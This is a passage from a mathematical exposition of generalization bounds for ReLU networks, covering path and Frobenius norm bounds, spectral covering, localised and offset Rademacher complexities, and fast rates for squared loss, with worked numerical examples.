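With κ = 5, R = 3.3 and n = 10,000, this is 0.33 whether the network has ten units or ten million. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the reduction to one unit relies on the rescaling property of ReLU and fails for general activations.

The bound has the right order. Since u·x = ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(−u·x), the class contains every linear function u·x with ‖u‖ ≤ κ/2. If all inputs have norm R, its complexity is therefore at least κR/(2√2·√n), so the upper bound is too large by a factor of at most 5.7. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) uses the same pair of units for a lower bound in another norm.

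Weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights, also controls the path norm, because 2|a_j|‖w_j‖ ≤ a_j² + ‖w_j‖². *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) shows that a limit on the overall ℓ_p norm of the weights gives width-free bounds only for p ≤ 2. With a larger p, many small weights add too little to the norm. *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) uses the path norm as the finite-width version of a norm on infinitely wide networks, and as the penalty in training.

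### Peeling off one layer at a time

Let the network have L weight matrices A₁, …, A_L with ReLU between them. We limit the Frobenius norm of each matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) separately, and let κ be the product of the L limits.

Consider one layer A with Frobenius norm at most m, applied to the output f(x) of the layers below. The squared length of Σ_i s_i ReLU(A f(X_i)) is a sum over the rows of A. Each row contributes its squared norm times the squared signed sum of the same unit with its weights scaled to length 1. The squared norms add up to at most m², so the largest value again comes from spending everything on one row. Removing the absolute value and the ReLU as before gives

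E sup ‖Σ_i s_i ReLU(A f(X_i))‖ ≤ 2m · E sup ‖Σ_i s_i f(X_i)‖.

Neyshabur and colleagues repeated a step like this at each layer down to the input. The product of the limits m is κ, but each hidden layer also adds a factor of 2, so the resulting bound is of order 2^L κR/√n.

The factor 2 is generally unavoidable in a single step, but its accumulation across layers is an artefact. Golowich and colleagues give the example of networks with one unit per layer. At every depth, these networks compute the same functions, ReLU(w·x) with ‖w‖ ≤ κ, and their complexity is at most κR/√n.

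Their fix is to peel inside an exponential. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

E sup S ≤ (1/t) log E sup exp(tS),

where S is the signed sum of the network's outputs. The peeling inequality also holds with any convex increasing function applied to both sides, so the factors of 2 end up inside the logarithm:

E sup S ≤ (1/t) log[2^L E exp(tZ)], with Z = κ‖Σ_i s_i X_i‖.

The depth now contributes only (L log 2)/t. The mean of Z is at most κR√n. Flipping one sign changes Z by at most 2κR, which makes Z sub-Gaussian and bounds its fluctuation term by tκ²R²n/2. The best t is √(2L log 2)/(κR√n), and dividing by n gives their theorem:

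R̂_n ≤ κR (√(2L log 2) + 1)/√n.

For ten layers the factor in brackets is 4.7, compared with 2^10 = 1,024 in the older argument. A second theorem assumes a limit on the sum of absolute weights into each unit. If κ₁ is the product of these limits and every input coordinate is at most 1 in absolute value, the bound is 2κ₁√(L + 1 + log d)/√n. This bound suits inputs with many coordinates, for which R is large. Jiao and colleagues use a bound of this form to analyse networks with more parameters than data points.

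Any bound for this class must include the product κ, because networks with one unit per layer already have complexity at least κR/(2√2·√n) when all inputs have norm R. The theorem is therefore tight up to a factor of order √L.

### The product of norms for ten layers

Let L = 10 and R = 1, and give every matrix the same Frobenius norm.

| norm of each matrix | product κ | bound at n = 10,000 | n needed for a bound below 1 |
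|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.047 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 57.7 | 2.7 | 74,000 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 48 | 23 million |
| 3 | 59,049 | 2,800 | 78 billion |

If the network clips its output to [−1, 1], the complexity never exceeds 1, and the same bounds still apply by contraction. The bound is therefore informative at norm 1.5 with a few hundred thousand data points, but useless at norm 3 for any realistic sample size. For squared loss with the constants of the running example, the excess risk bound multiplies the complexity by 12, which raises the required sample size from 74,000 to about 11 million.

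A Frobenius norm of 1.5 is small. A 10 × 10 matrix has this norm when every weight has absolute value 0.15, and a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has it when every weight has absolute value 0.0015. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has norm 31.6.

This method works poorly on the running example. The weights can be as large as 1, and each hidden layer needs one extra unit to carry the constant coordinate forward, which adds 1 to the squared norm of its matrix. The three norms are then at most √111, √111 and √11. With R = √11, the bound at n = 10,000 is 37, compared with 0.79 for the bound from a single cover and the parameter count. The norm bound is smaller only if the product of the norms is below about 7.8.

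These limits must be fixed before training, but the norms of a trained network are known only afterwards. The usual remedy is to apply the bound to the limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on simultaneously, giving the j-th limit a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)) so that the total is δ. This at most doubles κ and adds a small extra term. Using separate limits for every layer loosens the bound more. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) gives a further factor of √L for one such bound.

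### Covering with spectral norms

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. It never exceeds the Frobenius norm and can be much smaller. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* bounds the entropy by a product of spectral norms. Let ρ_j limit the spectral norm of A_j. Fix reference matrices before seeing the data, for example zero or the identity, and let β_j limit the sum of the Euclidean norms of the rows of A_j minus its reference. In root mean square distance on the sample,

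H(ε) ≤ (R²P²/ε²) log(2W²), where P = ρ₁ ⋯ ρ_L · (Σ_j (β_j/ρ_j)^(2/3))^(3/2)

and W is the largest dimension of any matrix, including the input dimension.

The proof covers one layer at a time using Maurey's sparsification lemma. A matrix with limited row norms, applied to the sample, is a weighted average of at most 2W² matrices, each with a single nonzero entry. Drawing k of these at random according to the weights and averaging them gives an expected squared error proportional to 1/k. Some draw must do at least as well as this expectation, so k of order 1/ε² is enough for an error of ε. There are at most (2W²)^k possible draws, and the logarithm of this number is k log(2W²), so the width enters only through a logarithm. An error in one layer grows by a factor of at most ρ_j in each later layer j, and the proof divides the allowed error among the layers to minimise the total entropy.

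*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* applies the result to classifiers. The margin at a data point is the output for the correct label minus the largest other output. For a fixed margin τ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class has an error rate of at most the share of training points with margin τ or less, plus

8/n + 72RP log(2W) log(n)/(τ√n) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

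The better route depends on the matrices. Suppose nine layers are 100 × 100 orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, and the output layer has norm 1. The spectral norms multiply to 1 and P is about 2,700, while the Frobenius norms multiply to a billion. But if every matrix has rank one, its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. With zero references, P is then at least L^(3/2) times the product of the norms. For ten layers that factor is 32, while peeling gives 4.7. Even in the orthogonal example with a margin of 1, the term with P exceeds 1 until n is about 10^15.

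Bounding only the spectral norms is not enough. Golowich and colleagues prove that the complexity of such a class can be as large as √W times the product of the norms times R/√n, although for more than one layer their construction uses an activation that does not act on each unit separately.

### Why chaining matters here

For a class with v parameters, chaining improved the order of the bound only by a factor of √(log n). The improvement is much larger here, where the entropy has the form A/ε² with A = R²P² log(2W²). This is the earlier case of entropy exponent γ = 2, where a single cover gives order (A/n)^(1/4) and chaining gives √(A/n) log n. The log n factor appears because each level of the chain contributes 6√(A/n) and the number of levels grows like log n.

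The difference arises because a single-cover bound uses the entropy at the finest radius for every function. Entropy of order log(1/ε) is only slightly larger there than at a coarse radius, but entropy of order 1/ε² is much larger.

Chaining still gives the smaller bound only when n exceeds about 1.5 million times A. For functions in [−1, 1], a bound of 0.01 requires n to be 3.2 billion times A with a single cover and about 120 million times A with chaining.

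### Newer work on depth, initial weights and trained weights

Golowich and colleagues also found a bound without any explicit depth. Suppose the Frobenius norms multiply to at most κ and the spectral norms to at least Γ. Then among the first r layers, some matrix has a ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm of at most (κ/Γ)^(1/r), which is close to 1 for large r. Such a matrix is nearly of rank one. Replacing it by a matrix of rank one changes the output little, and everything after it becomes a function of a single number with limited slope. The network then has the complexity of at most r layers, up to logarithms. Balancing the two errors gives, up to a constant,

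κR · log^(3/4)(n) √(log(κ/Γ)) / n^(1/4),

with each logarithm replaced by 1 if it is smaller. Ignoring constants, this is below κR√(L/n) at n = 10,000 only for networks with about 2,800 layers or more.

Later proofs keep the rate 1/√n. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) replaces √L with the square root of a sum over layers, which stays bounded at any depth if the terms shrink fast enough. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) covers a family of function classes for deep networks with many activation functions, and gives an explicit dependence on depth, in almost all cases at most √L or L up to logarithms. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) extends path norms to several layers and to general Lipschitz activations.

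Other bounds measure how far the weights move from their initial values, because training often moves the weights of a wide network only slightly, while the random initial weights already have a large norm. For one hidden layer, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds* replaces the path norm of the weights with the path norm of their difference from initialization. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) needs a Frobenius limit only on the first layer of a deep network and spectral limits on the rest, but the sample size is exponential in B²/ε², where B is the Frobenius limit and ε the accuracy. In the basic case behind this result, a matching lower bound shows that the exponential is unavoidable. For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 100, ignoring logarithmic factors.

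In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) replace factors exponential in the depth with polynomial ones for gradient descent that stays near its random start. They assume that the network's linearisation at the start separates the classes with a fixed margin. The required width grows like L^16, where L is the depth, and this factor alone is 10^16 for ten layers.

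Other bounds use quantities computed from the trained network. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) uses the singular values of the trained weight matrices, and its bound is smaller when they fall off quickly. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the spectra of the hidden features instead of bounding them by a product of norms, which can make the bound smaller by a factor exponential in the depth.

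### Networks with few active units

Norm limits ignore how many units respond to a given input. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, study one hidden layer of W units, of which at most k are active at any input, although different inputs may activate different units. The functions are Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j·x − b_j) on a fixed set of inputs with norm at most R, now with separate biases. The largest |a_j| times the largest ‖w_j‖ is at most λ, and the largest |a_j| times the largest |b_j| is at most μ. The limit of k active units must hold at every point of the input set, not just on the sample. Then

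R̂_n ≤ CλR · min{k, √(Wk/n) log^(3/2)(2n)} + kμ/√n.

The proof counts the number t_j of sample points at which each unit j is active, and these counts add up to at most kn. A signed sum over t_j points has size about √t_j, and by Cauchy–Schwarz these square roots add up to at most √(Wkn). A chaining argument over all activation counts at once extends this to the worst unit at every count. The covers in this argument shift each approximating unit slightly downwards, so that wherever a unit is off at a data point, its approximation is off there too.

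For the lower bound, let q be the smaller of ⌊W/k⌋ and n, and suppose the inputs have at least q dimensions. Li and colleagues place the inputs on q orthogonal directions and assign k parallel units to each. Every group can choose its own sign, and the expected complexity on a random sample is at least

(1/(4√2)) · [λR · min{k, √(Wk/n)} + kμ/√n].

The upper and lower bounds thus agree up to constants and the factor log^(3/2)(2n). Any bound for this class must depend on the width, because k limits the activity at each input, not the number of useful units.

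The result settles the order but does not give useful numerical bounds. The proof gives C of about 430, or 220 without biases. Two simpler bounds also hold: k(λR + μ), from the size of the outputs, and 2W(λR + μ)/√n, from ignoring sparsity. Without biases, the new bound can be smaller than both only if n exceeds about 4·10^18.

The choice of input set also matters. Suppose the biases are zero and the limit of k active units holds on the whole ball of radius R. Almost every x activates exactly the nonzero units that −x does not, so the network has at most 2k nonzero units and the complexity is only of order kλR/√n. If the biases may be as large as (√3/2)λR, the complexity depends on W again, because each group of units can be made active only on its own small cap of the ball, and a dimension of order log(2q) is enough to fit all the caps.

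### What a norm limit gives up

When the path norm is limited, a network of moderate width can approximate much wider ones. Maurey's sampling argument shows that any network with one hidden layer and path norm κ, however wide, lies within κR/√m in root mean square of a network with m units. When m is large, most of the loss in approximation therefore comes from the limit on κ, not from the limit on width.

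A network whose spectral norms multiply to κ cannot have a slope above κ. Changes in slope also require norm. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit changes the slope at a single point, by at most its contribution to the path norm. The function |x| has slopes of only ±1 but needs path norm 2, because its slope jumps by 2 at zero. A zigzag with slopes ±1 and 100 corners needs a path norm of at least 200. Maiale and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some norm-limited ReLU networks of any depth cannot approximate |x|.

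They also use Rademacher complexity to derive general limits on approximation. Consider n points on a grid in [0, 1]^d with spacing n^(−1/d). Functions with slope at most 1 can take the values ±½n^(−1/d) at these points with any pattern of signs, so their complexity is at least ½n^(−1/d). If networks of fixed depth and norm product κ come within ε of all these functions, then ½n^(−1/d) is at most ε plus a constant times κ/√n. For d > 2, choosing n so that the last term is half of the left side shows that ε is at least of order κ^(−2/(d−2)). With d = 10, halving this lower bound requires 16 times the norm product.

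Known constructions need far larger norms. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) build networks of any sufficiently large width, with κ denoting the product of the Frobenius norms of the weight matrices. For bounded functions of ten variables with slope at most 1, their networks have 11 weight matrices and an error of order κ^(−1/56). Halving the error multiplies κ by 2^56, about 7·10^16. The error falls more slowly with κ in deeper networks, so they keep the networks as shallow as the construction allows.

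The norm needed to approximate the target grows more slowly as the error shrinks if the target is a composition of functions of few variables. For example, a function of 16 variables can be built as a binary tree from bounded functions of two variables with slope at most 1. Under the theorem of Huang and colleagues for such compositions, halving the error multiplies the norm by 2^24, about 17 million, compared with 2^89 under their theorem for general functions of 16 variables.

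## From the supremum to the excess risk: slow and fast rates

The bounds so far control the largest gap between sample average and true mean over a whole class. Applied directly to the learned network, they give an excess risk bound of order 1/√n. But if the learned network is close to the target, their losses nearly agree at most data points, so the difference has small variance and its mean is easier to estimate. For squared loss, this improves the rate to 1/n, up to logarithms.

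Write h_g = ℓ_g − ℓ_f₀ for the excess loss of a network g at a data point. Its true mean P h_g is the excess risk. Let ĝ be the empirical risk minimiser. If the class contains the target f₀, then P_n h_ĝ ≤ 0, and therefore

P h_ĝ ≤ (P − P_n) h_ĝ.

The slow and the fast rate come from two ways of bounding the right side.

### The slow rate

The simplest way is to take the supremum over the whole class. Suppose that |h_g| ≤ M for every network and that h_g changes by at most λ times the change in the prediction. Let N(ε) be the covering number of the networks for the largest difference at the n sample points, in the worst case over samples. Jiao and colleagues show that for every radius ε

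E sup_g |(P_n − P) h_g| ≤ 2M √(2 log(2N(ε))/n) + 2λε.

This is the earlier single-cover bound applied to the excess losses, with the factor 2 from symmetrisation.

McDiarmid's inequality turns this into a bound for a single sample. If changing one data point changes a quantity by at most c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the quantity exceeds its mean by at most c√(n log(1/δ)/2). Here c is 2M/n, so the extra term is M√(2 log(1/δ)/n).

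In the running example, h_g = (f₀ − g)² + 2ξ(f₀ − g), which lies between −1 and 8, so M = 8. The slope of the squared loss is at most 6. At radius 0.01, rounding each weight to the nearest of 399,300 values gives an entropy of 2,979 nats. For n = 1,000,000 the bound is 1.24 + 0.12 = 1.36. The all-zero network has excess risk at most 1 without any data, so the bound is useless even with more than 4,000 data points per parameter. Bounding the complexity of the networks first and then removing the loss by contraction gives 1.05, which is still above 1.

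### Why the slow rate is wasteful

The factor M describes the worst network in the class. Suppose we already know that the excess risk of ĝ is at most r. In the running example the second moment of its excess loss is then at most 8r, as the next subsection shows. By the finite-class bound, the largest deviation among networks with such a small second moment is about

√(2 · 8r · 2,979/n) = √(0.0477 r) for n = 1,000,000,

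ignoring the smaller terms. This is a new bound on the excess risk of ĝ, and we can insert it as the next r. Starting from the trivial value 4, the bounds are 0.44, 0.14, 0.083, 0.063 and 0.055, and they converge to 0.0477. The limit solves r = √(0.0477 r), an equation whose solution is proportional to 1/n, not 1/√n.

This calculation is only a sketch, since each round holds only with high probability and neglects the envelope.

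### The variance–mean condition

The calculation works because a small excess risk forces a small second moment. The general requirement, also called a Bernstein condition, is that for some constant α and every network in the class

P h_g² ≤ α P h_g.

For squared loss it follows from factoring the difference of two squares:

h_g = (Y − g)² − (Y − f₀)² = (f₀ − g)(2Y − g − f₀).

If b bounds |Y|, |g| and |f₀|, the factors are at most 2b and 4b in absolute value, and the envelope is 8b². The excess risk P h_g equals P(g − f₀)², as the first section showed, so bounding the second factor by 4b gives

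P h_g² ≤ 16b² P(f₀ − g)² = 16b² P h_g,

so the condition holds with α = 16b².

These constants are generous. In the running example b = 2, so the formulas give an envelope of 32 and α = 64, whereas the exact envelope is 8. For α, independence of the noise gives

P h_g² = P[(f₀ − g)² (4Eξ² + (f₀ − g)²)] ≤ 8 P h_g,

because Eξ² ≤ 1 and |f₀ − g| ≤ 2. Massart and Nédélec do the same calculation for responses and predictions in [0, 1] and get α = 2, since a variable in [0, 1] has variance at most 1/4.

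The condition concerns the excess loss. It would be false for the loss itself, because the loss at the target is ξ², whose second moment does not shrink as the network improves.

Other losses satisfy the condition with α = λ²/c if their slope is at most λ and the risk rises at least quadratically around the target, meaning P h_g ≥ c P(g − f₀)². In classification, α depends on the label probabilities. Let the label be 0 or 1, and let η(x) be the probability of label 1 at x. The best classifier s picks the more likely label. Where another classifier g disagrees with s, its expected error is higher by |2η(x) − 1|. If this difference is at least m > 0 everywhere, then P h_g ≥ m · P(g ≠ s). The excess loss h_g is −1, 0 or 1, and is 0 where g = s, so P h_g² ≤ P(g ≠ s) and α = 1/m.

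For classifiers of VC dimension V, with s in the class, Massart and Nédélec prove that the expected excess risk is at most a constant times

(V/(nm)) · (1 + log(nm²/V)) if m > √(V/n),

and at most a constant times √(V/n) for smaller m. No method can beat the smaller of √(V/n) and V/(nm) by more than a constant factor over all such distributions. With V = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the change occurs at m = 0.01. For m = 0.5 the upper bound is 0.0018 up to its constant, compared with 0.01 for the slow rate. The labels are still wrong up to a quarter of the time in this case, so a fast rate does not require nearly noiseless data. It requires that no input has two almost equally likely labels.

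### Where the condition fails

Absolute loss is the standard example. Let Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability and predict a constant t in [−1, 1]. Then |Y − t| = 1 − tY, so every t has the same risk, 1. The excess loss relative to the prediction 0 is −tY, which has mean zero and second moment t², so no α satisfies the condition.

If instead +1 has probability (1 + m)/2 for some m > 0, the best prediction is 1. The excess loss of t is ±(1 − t), with mean m(1 − t) and second moment (1 − t)². The condition holds with α = 2/m, which is too large to be useful when m is very small. For continuous responses, the condition holds with α = 1/c if the density of Y is at least c between its median and every prediction in the class, because the risk then rises by at least c(t − median)².

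The fast rate can also fail, even with squared loss, when the class misses f₀ and we measure excess risk relative to its best member g*. Consider a class with only two functions, the constants +1 and −1. Let the target be the constant 1/√n and the noise ±1 with equal probability. Then g* is +1, and its risk is lower than that of −1 by 4/√n. The empirical risk minimiser picks whichever constant has the same sign as the average response. That average has mean 1/√n and standard deviation about 1/√n, so it is negative about 16% of the time. The expected excess risk is therefore about 0.63/√n, which is the slow rate.

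A convex class avoids this, as Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2004), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, point out. If g and g* belong to a convex class, so does every point g* + t(g − g*) on the segment between them. Its risk exceeds that of g* by

2t P[(g* − f₀)(g − g*)] + t² P(g − g*)²,

which cannot be negative for any t in [0, 1]. The first expectation is therefore at least zero, and setting t = 1 shows that the excess risk relative to g* is at least P(g − g*)². Networks of a fixed width do not form a convex class, because the average of two of them generally needs twice the width.

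The usual remedy for networks is to keep comparing with f₀. The condition then holds whether or not the class contains f₀, but the bound multiplies the approximation error by a factor larger than 1. In the two-function example the approximation error is about 1, so a bound that includes twice that error gives no information about the choice between the two functions.

### A fast rate for a finite list

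For finitely many functions, the condition gives a fast rate in a few lines. Let the list contain N networks, and suppose that h_g never strays further than b from its mean. By Bernstein's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every g on the list satisfies

P h_g − P_n h_g ≤ √(2α P h_g · t/n) + bt/(3n), where t = log(N/δ).

The square root is at most ½P h_g + αt/n, because 2√(xy) ≤ x + y. Moving ½P h_g to the left side and doubling gives

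P h_g ≤ 2P_n h_g + (2α + 2b/3) · log(N/δ)/n.

In the running example, α = 8 and b = 9, so the factor in brackets is 22. For the network stored in 32 bits, log N is 5,124. If the list contains the target, P_n h_ĝ ≤ 0, and integrating over δ gives an expected excess risk of at most 22(log N + 1)/n. The table compares this with the finite-class bound from the first section:

| n | slow bound | fast bound |
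|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 11.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.011 |

The fast bound is the smaller one only when n exceeds about 46,000. For small samples, its larger constant outweighs its better rate.

With real-valued weights we apply the bound to the centres of a sup-norm cover. Moving from ĝ to its nearest centre changes the excess loss by at most 6ε at every data point. This happens once in P h and twice in 2P_n h, so

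P h_ĝ ≤ 18ε + 22 log(N(ε)/δ)/n.

For n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.25 at radius 0.01, where the slow bound was 1.36. This bound falls to 0.089 at the best radius, which is about 0.0003.

The argument needs a list of functions fixed before the sample is drawn, so it does not apply to networks with unlimited weights, which have no finite sup-norm cover. Using a single radius also gives a slower rate than necessary when the entropy grows like a power. If H(ε) = ε^(−γ), the bound above has order n^(−1/(1+γ)), and localisation improves this for γ < 2.

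### Localisation

Localisation means taking the supremum only over networks of small excess risk. Let Z(r) be the supremum of (P − P_n)h_g over all networks with P h_g ≤ r. For these networks, the second moment of h_g is at most αr. Let φ(r) be an upper bound on the expected value of Z(r) such that φ(r)/√r is nonincreasing in r. Bartlett and colleagues call φ sub-root if it is also nonnegative and nondecreasing.

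**From the mean to one sample.** McDiarmid's inequality would add a term proportional to M/√n, however small the ball is. Talagrand's concentration inequality replaces M with the standard deviation. Bousquet's version of it has explicit constants and covers one-sided suprema. If no h_g strays further than b from its mean, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t)

Z(r) ≤ E Z(r) + √(2t(αr + 2b E Z(r))/n) + bt/(3n).

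For a single function, E Z(r) is zero and this bound is Bernstein's inequality. For r = 0.05 in the running example, with n = 1,000,000 and 95% confidence, the extra term in McDiarmid's inequality is 0.020, while the extra terms in this bound total about 0.003.

Splitting the square root and again using 2√(xy) ≤ x + y gives the simpler form

Z(r) ≤ 2φ(r) + √(2αrt/n) + 4bt/(3n).

Jiao and colleagues emphasise that the better concentration inequality does not produce a fast rate on its own. If φ(r) were the complexity of the whole class, the bound would still have order 1/√n.

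**Peeling.** The inequality holds for a radius chosen in advance, but the excess risk of ĝ depends on the sample. Peeling therefore applies the inequality to a sequence of balls with radii r_j = 2^j r₀, for j = 0, 1, 2, …. Set t_j = log(2/δ) + j. The inequality for r_j then fails with probability at most (δ/2)e^(−j), and these probabilities add up to less than δ. Suppose r₀ is large enough that Z(r_j) ≤ r_j/4 for every j on the samples where all the inequalities hold.

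Take any network with P h_g > r₀. It lies in some shell r_(j−1) < P h_g ≤ r_j, and r_j is less than 2P h_g. So

P h_g ≤ P_n h_g + r_j/4 ≤ P_n h_g + ½P h_g,

and P h_g ≤ 2P_n h_g. If instead P h_g ≤ r₀, then P h_g ≤ P_n h_g + r₀/4. Since P h_g is not negative, P_n h_g is at least −r₀/4, and therefore P h_g ≤ 2P_n h_g + r₀/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class thus satisfies

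P h_g ≤ 2P_n h_g + r₀/2.

**The fixed point.** It remains to find r₀. Let r* be the solution of φ(r) = r/16. For r ≥ r*, the term 2φ(r) is at most r/8, because φ(r)/r falls as r grows. The other two terms are at most r/16 each once r is at least 512αt/n and 22bt/n. These requirements become easier in larger shells, since t_j grows by 1 while the radius doubles. (This step needs log(2/δ) ≥ 1, or δ below about 0.7.) So we can take

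r₀ = r* + (512α + 22b) log(2/δ)/n.

Jiao and colleagues state this fast-rate theorem with an entropy bound in place of r*. Up to absolute constants, the remainder is (M + α)(log(2N(ε)) + log(1/δ))/n + λε.

The theorem holds for all networks at once, so it also covers imperfect training and a class that misses the target. Comparing ĝ with the best network in the class, as in the first section, and taking expectations gives

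expected excess risk ≤ 2 · approximation error + 2 · expected optimisation error + remainder.

The slow bound multiplies these two errors by 1. Bartlett and colleagues' bound multiplies them by K/(K − 1) for any K > 1, but a factor near 1 requires a large K, and the remainder grows in proportion to K.

### Solving the fixed-point equation

For a VC-type class of dimension v with a constant envelope M, the bound that combines envelope and variance gives

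φ(r) = C [√(vαrΛ/n) + vMΛ/n],

where Λ is the logarithm of a constant times M/√(αr). The equation φ(r) = r/16 holds at the latest when both terms are at most r/32, which happens when r is at least 1,024C²αvΛ/n and 32CMvΛ/n. Since r is then of order v/n, Λ is about ½ log(n/v) plus a constant. The excess risk is therefore at most of order

(α + M) · v log(n/v)/n.

The logarithm appears because the radius of the ball falls like √(v/n), and the entropy at that radius is about v log(n/v). In the slow rate, the entropy integral ran up to a fixed radius, so chaining removed a factor of √(log n). Massart and Nédélec show that the logarithm is necessary for half-spaces in two or more dimensions, apart from a factor that is zero in the noiseless case. For the class of all subsets of a finite set with V elements, the rate has no logarithm.

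If the entropy grows like ε^(−γ) with γ < 2, then φ(r) has order r^((2−γ)/4)/√n, and the fixed point has order n^(−2/(2+γ)). Van der Vaart and Wellner describe a shortcut, which is to find the smallest δ with J(δ) ≤ √n δ², where J is the entropy integral, and take δ² as the rate. For γ = 1 the rate is n^(−2/3), which at n = 1,000,000 is 0.0001, compared with 0.001 for the slow rate. The advantage over the slow rate disappears as γ approaches 2. For γ > 2 the finest links of the chain dominate φ(r), and their size does not depend on r, so localisation leaves this bound at n^(−1/γ).

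### Local Rademacher complexities

Massart had already used a fixed point of this kind in 2000, with an expected supremum that depends on the unknown distribution P. Bartlett and colleagues replaced it with the Rademacher complexity of the ball. In their theorem ψ(r) is a sub-root upper bound on α times the complexity of the functions with P h² ≤ r, and r* solves ψ(r) = r. For an empirical risk minimiser over a class that contains the target, the excess risk is at most

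704 r*/α + (a term of order 1/n).

Their second version lowers 704 to 6 by avoiding the shells. It enlarges the class to its star hull, which contains βh for every h in the class and every β between 0 and 1. Any function with P h² > r then has a scaled-down copy inside the ball, and a deviation of the copy implies a proportional deviation of the original, so one ball is enough for the whole class. The star hull is only slightly richer than the original class, because covering the extra multiples at radius ε takes about 2/ε values of β. Its complexity is also automatically sub-root.

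The theorem still depends on the unknown distribution P. Bartlett and colleagues show that, with high probability, the L₂(P) ball of squared radius r lies inside the ball of squared radius 2r in the L₂ norm on the sample. A version of ψ computed from the data alone therefore gives a valid bound. Under mild conditions, its fixed point is within a constant factor of the fixed point of the original ψ, though the factor they prove is 3,969 when α ≤ 10. Repeatedly inserting the current bound into ψ, as in the sketch above, finds the fixed point quickly, since each step at least halves the logarithm of the bound's ratio to r*.

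Nonnegative losses in [0, 1] can also be treated without the variance–mean condition. Because they satisfy P ℓ² ≤ P ℓ, localisation around zero loss gives an excess risk of order √(L*r*) + r*, where L* is the smallest risk in the class. This has the fast order r* if L* is at most of order r*, and the slow order √r* if L* is bounded away from zero.

### Offset complexity

Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan proposed a method in 2015 that needs neither balls nor shells. For squared loss its idea takes one line. Let a_i = (g − f₀)(X_i) for a network g. Because P_n h_ĝ ≤ 0, the empirical minimiser satisfies P_n a² ≤ 2P_n(ξa). Doubling this and subtracting P_n a² from both sides gives

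P_n (ĝ − f₀)² ≤ sup_g (1/n) Σ_i [4ξ_i a_i − a_i²].

The negative term does the work of localisation. A network far from f₀ has a large signed sum, but it pays for this with a large penalty. For N networks and noise in [−1, 1], the exponential moment of 4tξ_i a_i − t a_i² is at most exp((8t² − t)a_i²), which equals 1 for t = 1/8. The same argument as for the finite-class bound then gives

E P_n (ĝ − f₀)² ≤ 8 log N/n.

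For the 32-bit network at n = 1,000,000 this is 0.041. The offset Rademacher complexity is the version with random signs in place of the noise:

E sup_g (1/n) Σ_i [s_i a_i − c a_i²], with a constant c > 0.

The short calculation bounds the error only at the observed inputs. The value 0.11 for the same network applies to new inputs, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Extending the calculation to new inputs also requires comparing P_n a² with P a².

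Liang and colleagues also handle non-convex classes, in two steps. After finding ĝ, they minimise the empirical risk again over all segments that join ĝ to other members of the class. In the example with the constants +1 and −1, the second step can choose any constant between them, which removes the slow rate. Offset methods also suit unbounded noise, where Bousquet's inequality does not apply directly.

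### The size of the absolute constant

In the running example, M + α = 16. For n = 1,000,000 and radius 0.01, the fast-rate theorem of Jiao and colleagues has a complexity term of 0.048 and a cover term of 0.06, each multiplied by an unspecified absolute constant. These constants determine whether the bound is informative. The table shows the complexity term from proofs with explicit constants, using H = 2,979 and ignoring the cover term and all lower-order terms.

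| argument | coefficient of H/n | value at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| fixed list, Bernstein and union bound | 22 | 0.066 |
| star hull, Bartlett and colleagues | 96 | 0.29 |
| peeling, as derived above | 2,048 | 6.1 |
| peeling, Bartlett and colleagues | 11,264 | 34 |

With a million data points, both peeling bounds are above 4, the largest possible excess risk, so they are vacuous. They are this loose because of the proofs. For example, requiring φ(r) ≤ r/16 instead of φ(r) ≤ r makes the fixed point 16² = 256 times larger, because φ(r) is proportional to √r. Bartlett and colleagues say that their constants are probably far from optimal.

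A localised bound with a constant of 2,048 proves the rate. For a numerical bound, however, the fixed list is the better choice when the class has bounded weights. The list cannot be used when the weights are unlimited, and the star-hull version is then the better starting point.

### A condition that holds only approximately

Flow matching trains generative models. A network learns a velocity field v that moves points from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to the data distribution. Training is a regression with squared loss. The inputs are a time and a point on a path between a random starting point and a data point, and the response is the velocity of that path. The target v* is the average velocity given the inputs.

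Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, measure excess risk relative to the best network in the class, v̄. Networks form a non-convex class that generally misses v*, so the exact condition can fail, as it does for two constants. Expanding the square and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the cross term, they prove instead that

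E‖v − v̄‖² ≤ 2 · (excess risk of v relative to v̄) + 4 · approximation error.

The extra term is unavoidable. In the two-constant example the left side is 4 and the right side is 4 + 4/n.

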